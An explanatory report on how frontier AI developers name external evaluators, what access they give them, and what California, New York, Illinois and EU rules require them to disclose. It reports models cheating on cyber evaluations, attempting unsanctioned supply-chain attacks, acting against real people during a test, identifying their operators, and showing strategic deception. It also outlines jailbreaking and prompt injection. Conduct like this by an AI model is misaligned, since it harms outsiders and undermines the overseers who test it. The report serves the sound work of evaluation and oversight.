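# How frontier AI developers named external evaluators and described their access

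## What external testing of a frontier model is and where it is reported

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Before releasing one, developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI test it for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in its protections. They often also let government institutes, nonprofits and specialist companies test the model or review the developer's evidence about it. These outside organizations are usually called external evaluators or third-party evaluators.

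The public mostly learns about external testing from system cards, which Google calls model cards. In these documents, developers describe a model's testing, risks and safeguards at release. The developer writes the whole card, including the passages about external evaluators. Some evaluators also publish their own reports, and rules in California and the European Union now require developers to document part of their arrangements with evaluators.

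In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI, the British government's testing body, wrote that external testing is useful because outsiders can check a company's claims without sharing its interest in the answer, can choose which risks to examine, and may find things the company missed. AISI judged the science too young for such testing to certify that a system is safe.

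### The testers

Those British testers work for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it on 14 February 2025. That day's government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle added that its work would not change. The institute tests whether models can help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, whether they can act without human control, and how strong their safeguards are. More recently it has also looked for misaligned behaviour. In October 2026 The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* relayed a newspaper report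 that the US government had stopped asking American developers not to share unreleased models with the institute. If that report is right, the institute's absence from an earlier system card may not have been the developer's choice.

The American counterpart has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, so "AISI" in a 2024 document can mean either country's institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing "artificial intelligence" across the federal government with the preferred term "Super Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The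 centre's page on NIST's website is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its list of tasks matches the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Readers can treat all three names as one body, and most documents from 2025 and 2026 use "CAISI".

CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and it also assesses Chinese models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

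Among the nonprofits, METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and it has recently also reviewed developers' assessments of their own risks. It publicly lists 15 model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. It describes 12 as partnerships with the developer and 3, all of Chinese models, as done without any company involvement. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts model access and free usage. Apollo Research, which started as a nonprofit in 2023, tests models for scheming, meaning hiding their aims, deceiving the people they work for or underperforming on purpose. SecureBio covers biology, above all whether a model can give laboratory help that would matter to someone making a pathogen.

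The companies Irregular and Gray Swan also appear often. Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests how well models can attack computer systems. Gray Swan specialises in getting past a model's defences. It uses jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file that the model will read.

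### Four kinds of testing and the access each needs

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses common terms to distinguish three levels of access an evaluator can have to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word. White-box access opens the whole system, including the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and the ability to train the model further. The paper still calls access black-box when the evaluator can read the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, which developers often hide from ordinary users or summarise for them.

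Which of these an evaluator needs depends on what it wants to find out. Capability testing measures what a model could do for someone trying to misuse it, or could do by itself. UK AISI described four methods in 2024. Automated question sets are quick and broad, and a second model grades the answers against experts' marking schemes. Agent tests give the model tools and a task. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, it must find an item hidden in a target computer system. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare people using the model with people using only existing tools such as internet search, and they take so much time that no evaluator can run one for every risk. NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

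For any of these, the version that ordinary users get is a poor test subject, because when it refuses to answer, the evaluator learns little about whether it could have answered. Evaluators therefore ask for a helpful-only version (OpenAI also says "railfree"), which the developer has trained or configured not to refuse dangerous requests. NIST reports that developers often supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed.

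Safeguard testing is done on the model together with the refusals, filters and monitors that users will encounter, which get in the way of capability testing. The evaluator attacks this system and counts the attacks that succeed. In February 2026 UK AISI published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that generates jailbreaks that work across many requests against the best-defended systems. An evaluator who knows how the filters work can search for gaps more efficiently, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the same knowledge would help real attackers if it leaked. A good result also applies only to the filters that were running during the test.

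Evaluators test for misaligned behaviour by observing what a model does when nobody has told it to misbehave. In simulations that UK AISI reported in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A helpful-only version is unsuitable for these tests because its extra training may have changed the dispositions under study. It helps to have a version close to release, access to its chain of thought, and a setting the model takes to be real. The last of these is hard to achieve. When UK AISI put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment, the agent identified the organisation running it and one of the operators, despite initial countermeasures.

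Sometimes the evaluator reviews the developer's own evidence instead of testing the model. This requires documents, logs and interviews with staff more than access to the model. METR has proposed three subjects for such reviews, none of which ordinary black-box access would settle: past incidents inside the company, and whether training might be suppressing signs of worse ones; whether the company's internal AI agents could do serious harm unnoticed; and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research.

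### A pre-release test, step by step

A developer and an external evaluator make an agreement before any testing begins. In the United States and Britain, developers have done so voluntarily. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in May 2026, cover testing before and after release and allow some of it to take place in classified settings. Such agreements include confidentiality terms, which can limit what the evaluator may publish.

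The developer then supplies a model. This is often a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. Training and adjustment may continue until shortly before launch, so the released model may differ from the one tested. The evaluator normally uses the model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another, while the model stays on the developer's computers. The testing window, the period in which the evaluator can use the model, then begins.

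Evaluators reuse much of their test material, including question sets and tasks, from one model to the next. UK AISI runs its tests on Inspect, a software framework it has made freely available. Staff still have to connect the new model, check that its tools work and close off the environment where it will act. Failures at this stage can be serious. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it described security changes to its test environment, with more still to do.

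The evaluator then turns to elicitation, which means drawing out the best performance the model is capable of. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the evaluator elicited it poorly. The remedies UK AISI lists are rewording the prompts, changing the model's settings, training it further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and building software around it that supplies tools and repeated attempts. To avoid overstating the model's abilities, the institute keeps the tasks it uses for this tuning separate from those it scores. Even so, it said in 2024 that it was a long way from being able to claim it had found the upper limit of what a model can do. In joint work with Irregular, UK AISI found that evaluators need to let recent models process very large amounts of text to see what they can do in cyber tasks. An evaluator with a small usage allowance can therefore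 miss an ability that a well-funded attacker would find.

The evaluator then interprets the scores by comparing them with those of human experts, novices or earlier models, and by reading transcripts to see how the model arrived at its answers. This reading can overturn a result, for example by showing that the model cheated. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Transcripts, especially those that include the chain of thought, also help the evaluator tell whether a model could not do a task or declined to.

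External testing may take longer than a launch schedule allows. In 2024, UK AISI set out a pilot scheme with three tiers of testing, where a worrying result in one triggers the next. The first tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. The second adds manual work and some expert red teaming, and the tests alone take one to two weeks. The third is a full expert exercise that takes several weeks. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the 2024 scheme, that is enough time for little more than the automated tests.

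The evaluator reports to the developer, which may fix a weakness before launch. If the evaluator has found a way past a filter, for example, the developer can block it and ask the evaluator to try again. The developer then writes a summary for the system card, which can run from a single line to several pages. The evaluator may also publish its own account. METR often does, and UK AISI did so for the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. CAISI has stopped making its reports public, according to ABC News, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The developer's summary may therefore be the only public record of a CAISI test.

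### Five questions to put to any document

The steps above are where the differences between one outside test and another arise, and five questions bring most of them out:

1. Who did the testing, and for which risks?
2. How long did they have, and how much of that time did they spend working?
3. Which version did they test: an early checkpoint or the final one, helpful-only or safeguarded?
4. What access did they have to the model, its chain of thought and the developer's own information?
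5. How independent were they in choosing the tests, in being paid and in publishing the results?

An invented but typical sentence, "External experts tested the model before launch," leaves all five points open. The experts could be a government institute's staff scientists or three contractors paid by the day. They could have started at any time before launch and worked for an afternoon or two months. They may have tested a checkpoint that the developer went on to train further. The sentence also doesn't indicate whether they saw more than a customer would, or whether they were free to disagree publicly with the company's account.

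The developer could have given a better description in one short sentence: "UK AISI spent ten working days on a helpful-only checkpoint, saw its full chain of thought, and may publish its findings without our approval." This at least partly answers every question. A careful reader would still want to know what the institute was looking for and how much the checkpoint differed from the model that went on sale.

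## What laws, codes and agreements ask developers to disclose about outside testers

No American law now in force requires a developer to write the fuller of those two sentences. California requires a brief statement about outside evaluators, and New York and Illinois have copied that requirement into laws that take effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice covers far more, but developers give most of that information to a regulator and need not publish it. Several developers have also made voluntary promises to the US government. Leaving a detail out of a system card therefore sometimes breaks a rule, but more often the rules allow it.

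### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its requirement about evaluators applies only to "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

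Such a company must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", and other steps taken under the company's safety framework. The act doesn't define "third-party evaluator" or say how to measure the extent of their involvement.

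On a plain reading, a developer could satisfy the act with a sentence like this invented one: "Third-party evaluators took part in our assessments of biological and cyber risk." It gives the extent of their involvement by listing two risk areas, without naming any evaluators. "No third-party evaluators were involved" would also be enough, because the act requires developers to report outside involvement but not to arrange it. Developers can include this disclosure in a system card instead of a separate report, so the cards described below are often legal documents too.

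The clause also requires summaries only of assessments of "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer could therefore probably leave out an outside test of, say, how easily a web page can trick its shopping assistant.

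A developer does not have to publish a transparency report just because it gives an evaluator access to a model. The act excludes access given mainly for development or evaluation from its definition of "deploying," so a company that lets an institute test a model and then keeps that model for its own staff does not have to publish a report. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the act exempts these summaries from public records requests.

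The act does, however, prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company would run a legal risk if it reported an outside test that never took place, but probably not if it failed to mention that a real test lasted three days, unless the omission made the rest of the passage misleading.

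The rules on redaction also do little to make developers name their evaluators. A developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. These duties apply only to redactions, so a developer that never had to include an evaluator's name can leave it out without explanation.

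An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to undergo yearly third-party audits of compliance with their own safety protocols, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow to meet the demand. The legislature dropped the requirement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without robust third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the act only in fairly egregious cases. That criticism seems right for the evaluator clause, at least. The phrase "the extent" gives a developer little to violate, and the evaluator, the outsider best placed to notice a misleading summary, may be barred by confidentiality terms from speaking about it.

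### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's clause on third-party evaluators word for word. It also uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and accepts a system card in place of a separate report. The laws differ slightly on the safety framework that large developers must publish. California's framework must describe how the company "approaches" the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, while New York's must describe "in detail" how the company "handles"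 it. New York's wording could yield more information about outside testers in general, but it doesn't oblige a developer to use any or to name those who tested a particular model.

New York's RAISE Act also lost an audit requirement before it was finalized, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Another New York State Senate bill would amend the act to bring in third-party verifiers, under regulations that a state office would revise as the market for verifiers developed.

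Illinois will require third-party audits of large AI developers under Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first law in the United States to mandate such audits. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Neither California nor New York has an equivalent requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

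Illinois's audit duty comes from SB 315, which can be confused with two other state bills. House Bill 4705, which Representative Daniel Didech introduced as the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, also provided for third-party audits of large frontier developers. Senate Bill 3261 also concerns AI safety. The bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) shows no recorded vote on it and a last action on 15 May 2026, when the Senate extended a deadline by a week.

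Unlike the model tests described so far, an Illinois audit checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and the auditor need not query the model. Under the enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It gets the unredacted versions of what the company has published, but the developer may require it to work on the developer's premises and may restrict its note-taking.

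Illinois requires the auditor's report to say whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, explain the methods and the information reviewed, list the audit's personnel and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions" within 30 days of receiving the report. Illinois requires far less disclosure about the people who test a company's models, for whom it repeats California's clause.

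The audit could still improve the record of model testing indirectly. Large developers must comply with their published frameworks, and from 2028 an outside auditor will check whether they did. If a developer promises in its framework to use external evaluators before every major release, an Illinois auditor should be able to find out whether it did.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. These companies must evaluate their models and assess and mitigate "systemic risks", but the act doesn't specify how. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to do this.

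Companies choose whether to sign the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will take adherence to the Code as evidence of compliance with the act. A signatory that ignores the Code risks losing that presumption. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act and demonstrate this by other means.

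The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code is the only instrument covered here that makes outside testing of the model itself the default. Signatories commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for systemic risk, in addition to running their own evaluations. The Code always treats four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management, and if the company does not control its conclusions.

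#### When a company may do without outsiders

The Code allows two exceptions to outside evaluation, neither of which covers a tight launch schedule. Under one, a company can skip the evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. The comparison covers each risk separately. The new model must present no materially different way for harm to arise, and it must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or a minor gain that adds no material risk. The company must also know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model might qualify, but this is much less likely for a flagship model that its developer advertises as a large advance.

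The other exception covers a company that looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The company must then account for the added uncertainty from having no outside evaluation when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

To be adequately qualified, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk concerned, and technical skill and experience in testing models. They must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any confidential commercial information they need to see. For evaluation teams in general, the Code's examples of expertise include a relevant doctorate, a published and widely used test, or three years' work in the field, and it accepts equivalent experience.

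#### The 20 business days

Under the Code's provisions on resources, evaluators are to have time to design or adapt their tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results. According to the Code, "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and evaluation methods.

The 20-day figure is the closest any of these rules comes to a standard for the length of a test, but it is introduced with "For example". The commitment itself is to give as much time as the risk, the method and the method's novelty call for, so a shorter test is not automatically a breach. The 20 days also include preparation and analysis, some of which an evaluator could do without using the model, so the figure isn't strictly a minimum testing window. Still, it is four working weeks, far longer than the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had. A company that allows a quarter of the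 suggested time should have a reason connected with the risk or the method.

As well as time, external evaluators are to have adequate computing power, engineering support and information, which may include the model's past test results and relevant training data. Where appropriate, they are also to have access to the model's chain of thought, its activations and a helpful-only version. The company may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an outside test without the evaluator's express permission.

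People also use these provisions to assess companies that never signed. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compared the provisions with the external testing of models from eight developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

#### What the regulator reads and what the public reads

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. If outsiders tested the model, the report must explain why the company chose them, based on the qualification criteria. It must describe the access and other resources they received, unless the evaluators give the AI Office that information themselves. It must also state whether and how their input informed the decision to go ahead. If no outsiders took part, the company must justify its use of an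 exception.

Together, these provisions cover most of the five questions from the previous section. A company could hardly explain why it chose an evaluator without identifying that evaluator, and "access and other resources" includes time and model versions. The Model Report must also include any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations permit and in a way that leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings.

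The AI Office gets all this without redactions, except any that national security law requires. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version. The interim version must cover the decision to proceed, including how outside evaluators influenced it, but can leave the evaluators' access and resources for the full report.

The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summarised version of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment's results and of the safety and security measures. The Code doesn't list the evaluators' names, time or access among the summary's required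 contents. If a system card omits all three, an outsider therefore can't tell whether the company reported them to the AI Office.

The Code gives outside evaluators clearer rights once a model is on the market. To help monitor the model, signatories will give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for selecting applicants. If evaluators follow certain rules, signatories may not retaliate against them for what they publish or, except in unusual cases, delay publication by more than 30 business days. The Code's appendix on outside evaluation before release sets no such limit on delays.

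#### Enforcement

The AI Act's obligations for these models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine their providers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provisions on outside evaluators have therefore been enforceable by fines for only four months.

How closely the AI Office checks the reports will depend partly on its staffing. When the Code was published, the experts who chaired the drafting of its safety chapter warned that the office needed many more skilled people, and they backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover the Model Reports, so outsiders have little chance of spotting a breach.

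### Voluntary commitments in the United States

No federal law requires a developer to submit a model for testing before release. Instead, some developers have agreements with CAISI. The first, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and NIST announced three more in May 2026. These agreements give the government an opportunity to test models but don't entitle the public to know about the testing. CAISI no longer publishes its reports, so it may have had access to a model even if the system card doesn't mention it.

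On 29 September 2026, a group of companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters story *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

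Here, as in Illinois, an "auditor" may not be someone who tests the model. An auditor of internal controls might examine who can approve a release and whether staff followed the procedure, without trying to get past the model's safeguards or measure what the model can do. If system cards in 2027 start to mention an external auditor, that won't by itself show that anyone outside the company tested the model. Illinois will also require its audit by law and prescribe the contents, while a company that misses the accord's deadline will have broken a commitment rather than a law.

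### From a legal duty to a company's own promise

SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how the company approaches "using third parties" to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Anthropic published its version, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025, shortly before the act took effect. Its section on external experts covers the use of third parties.

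The verb in a section of this kind shows how firm the commitment is, as two invented promises illustrate. A company could break the promise "We will give at least one independent evaluator access to every new flagship model before release", and a later system card could reveal that it had. "We may seek input from external experts where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. Both sentences describe an approach to using third parties, so either would probably meet California's requirement.

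The law also gives companies a reason to keep their promises about outside testing vague. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and in New York it will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A vague promise carries much less risk of that penalty than a precise one. This incentive conflicts with the law's aim of increasing transparency, although a company that wants to be trusted may still decide that a firm promise is worth the risk.

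METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical developer, is a model for developers who want firmer wording. It draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53, and it includes a separate heading for independent external assessors. A company that copied the Code's commitments into its American framework would turn a voluntary European standard into a promise that state authorities could enforce.

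### The instruments compared

| Instrument and status | Is outside testing required? | Must the tester be named? | Are time, version and independence covered? | Who reads the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: law, in force since 1 January 2026 | No. The developer summarises the extent of any involvement | No | No | The public, in the developer's own summary |
| New York RAISE Act: law, in force from 1 January 2027 | No. Same clause as California | No | No | The public, in the developer's own summary |
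| Illinois SB 315: law, in force from 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Not of the model. A yearly compliance audit is required | Model evaluators: no. Audit personnel: yes, in the audit report | Only the auditor's independence | The public and state authorities, in a redacted audit report |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary way of complying with a binding law | Yes, with two exceptions | In effect yes, to the AI Office. Not to the public | Yes, to the AI Office. At least 20 business days suits most risks | The AI Office in full. The public may get a summary |
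| CAISI agreements: voluntary | No. Developers agree to allow it | No public duty | No public duty | CAISI and the developer. CAISI has stopped making its reports public |
| White House accord: voluntary, with auditors due by 31 December 2026 | Companies promise to hire auditors, who may not test models | Unclear | Unclear. Standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 | Unclear |

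## Checking who did the testing

American law lets developers withhold their testers' names, and under the European Code developers give those names to the regulator. Public information about who tested a model therefore depends mostly on company habit. Most descriptions fall into one of four levels of detail: the developer names the tester and reports its findings, names the tester without findings, describes the tester only by type, or doesn't mention outside testing.

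### The four grades

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners, names Eleos AI Research and reports its findings. Eleos assessed the model's welfare, which concerns whether the model has experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic published the card on 7 April and the next day corrected its account of Eleos's findings to match the latest version of Eleos's report. Because the card names Eleos, an outsider can ask Eleos whether the corrected account is right.

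Google wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, its launch post of 18 November 2025, that it had given early access to "bodies like the UK AISI" and had obtained assessments from "Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and more". The post doesn't list the risks each organization examined or any of their findings.

xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) has a finding without a name. According to xAI, "third-party testing" showed that the model was still worse than a human professional at carrying out a cyberattack from start to finish. Phrases such as "independent experts" and "external red teamers" also describe testers only by type.

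The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Either nobody outside the company tested the model, or somebody did and the company didn't mention it. Sometimes a company doesn't publish a card at all. Fortune reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 without a safety report because, the company said, it was "not a frontier model".

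The grades measure how easily an outsider can check an account, not how much it contains. A reader learns more about Grok 4 from xAI's one sentence than about Gemini 3 from Google's list of names. But a journalist could check Google's account by writing to Apollo Research, and would have nobody to ask about xAI's.

A long card can also earn different grades for different testers, so it helps to read past the introduction. At the start of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic thanks "various external groups, including government organizations" for testing cyber abilities, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. This introduction identifies testers only by type, but later headings name Andon Labs, for alignment testing, and Eleos, and point to separate sections on outside testing of autonomy and cyber skills.

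### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk and grades companies on safety, compared eight developers' outside testing. It took its criteria from the EU Code's provisions on evaluators' qualifications and independence, their access and resources, and the privacy of their test data. It based the comparison on public documents and a survey that some of the companies answered.

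| Developer and model | Outside testers in the entry | Risks in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Misalignment, including self-preservation, deception and awareness of being tested |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | SecureBio, Pattern Labs, METR, Apollo Research, Gray Swan, FAR.AI, CAISI, UK AISI, Microsoft AI Red Team | Biology and chemistry, cyber, autonomy, deception, jailbreaks, psychological and social harms |
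| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | "Civil society and commercial organizations", unnamed | Autonomous systems, cyber, CBRN, societal risk |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Not mentioned | None |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Testing commissioned, testers unnamed | None |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Not mentioned | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | "General safety issues" |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | None |

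Three of the eight companies named a tester, two said they had used testers without naming them, and the other three have no entry. The entries for xAI and Z.ai are based on survey answers, so the comparison may overstate what those companies' model cards disclose.

The number of names is also a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. OpenAI's nine testers covered many risks, and some had narrow jobs. FAR.AI, for instance, tried jailbreaks against the model's biological safeguards and the wider system. Anthropic's two testers both looked at misalignment, so its shorter list is still useful to a reader worried about a model that deceives its users, but its entry contains no outside test of biological or cyber risk.

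### Anthropic

Anthropic tends to name the outside evaluators who test its models' alignment. The Future of Life Institute's earlier comparison, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), credited Apollo Research with extra testing for Anthropic's alignment assessment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports that UK AISI tested the model's alignment and its performance on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. The section on the cyber tests is about two pages long, and the section on alignment is about three. Anthropic says it ran most of the evaluations itself. Two other headings, "External Red Teaming" and "Additional external testing", don't name the evaluators, so readers need to search this card section by section, as with the card for Mythos Preview.

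Sometimes a tester's own publications include a name that is missing from the developer's introduction. UK AISI published an account of Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, so the institute was very likely one of the "government organizations" Anthropic thanked.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's lists are the longest. It told the Future of Life Institute in a July 2025 survey that five organisations had tested its o3 model. The US institute tested cyber and biological abilities. UK AISI tested those two as well as chemistry, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. METR measured autonomy and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in a task instead of doing it). Pattern Labs (now Irregular) tested cyberattacks and Apollo Research tested scheming. OpenAI also paid some private consultants, whom it didn't name.

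The list grew to nine for GPT-5, and several testers had new assignments. METR switched to testing whether the model could automate AI research, copy itself beyond human control or sabotage work. CAISI added chemistry and safeguards to its testing. One new tester, the Microsoft AI Red Team, belongs to a large investor in OpenAI. Readers can notice this kind of connection only when testers are named.

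OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published on 4 May for one of the company's smaller releases, names no external tester. It mentions outside testing only in a warning that the model might be able to do more than appeared in "our tests or the tests of our third-party partners". OpenAI doesn't say who those partners were or what they tested for, and the warning would still be true if they had tested only the larger GPT-5.5. If Instant counts as a new frontier model under California's SB 53, that warning is the only part of the card relevant to the act's clause on outside evaluators.

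The GPT-5.5 Instant system card mentions SecureBio, Gryphon Scientific and a group of scientists with doctorates, but none of them tested the model. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5, only supplied 350 virology questions this time, and OpenAI ran the test. Gryphon Scientific helped write a different question set, and the scientists answered some of the questions to provide a human score for comparison.

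OpenAI treats Instant as "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity, a first for its Instant models. On OpenAI's hardest set of artificial biology prompts, Instant's own training produced an acceptable answer 48% of the time, against 81% for the larger model, which the card calls GPT-5.5 Thinking. Automated monitors raised Instant's figure to 92%. Because the protection depended heavily on those monitors, an attack on them by a named outsider would have been worth reporting. OpenAI could fairly argue that Instant's capabilities didn't need much outside testing. Instant performs worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on OpenAI's cyber tests, and OpenAI gave its lower general ability as the reason for skipping tests of AI self-improvement.

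### Google DeepMind

In April 2025, reporters asked Google whether it had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to the American or British government testers. It didn't answer directly, according to Fortune (2025), although it had publicly pledged to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing its models' risks.

Seven months later, Google put the names of its testers in one document and their findings in another. The findings are in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which sets out how the model measured up to the company's policy on severe risks. For each of six areas, Google reports what outsiders concluded:

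- In chemistry and biology, the model might save time for trained users but gave others little help, and sometimes made things worse for them.
- In radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse "moderate", the second of four levels.
- In cybersecurity, it did some well-defined jobs faster than people but struggled with hard ones.
- In tests of extremism and harm to democracy, which used about 75,000 prompts, few answers were overtly harmful.
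- In sabotage of AI research, it was more able than earlier Gemini models but failed to complete complex plans consistently.
- In deception, it showed a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances".

Many cards that name their testers contain less than this. Yet Google attributes all of it to "third party evaluator(s)", and the bracketed "s" leaves open whether one organisation or several did the work in each area. The report does name Panoplia Laboratories, for a laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices with biological tasks. But that trial used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Panoplia didn't test the model the report covers.

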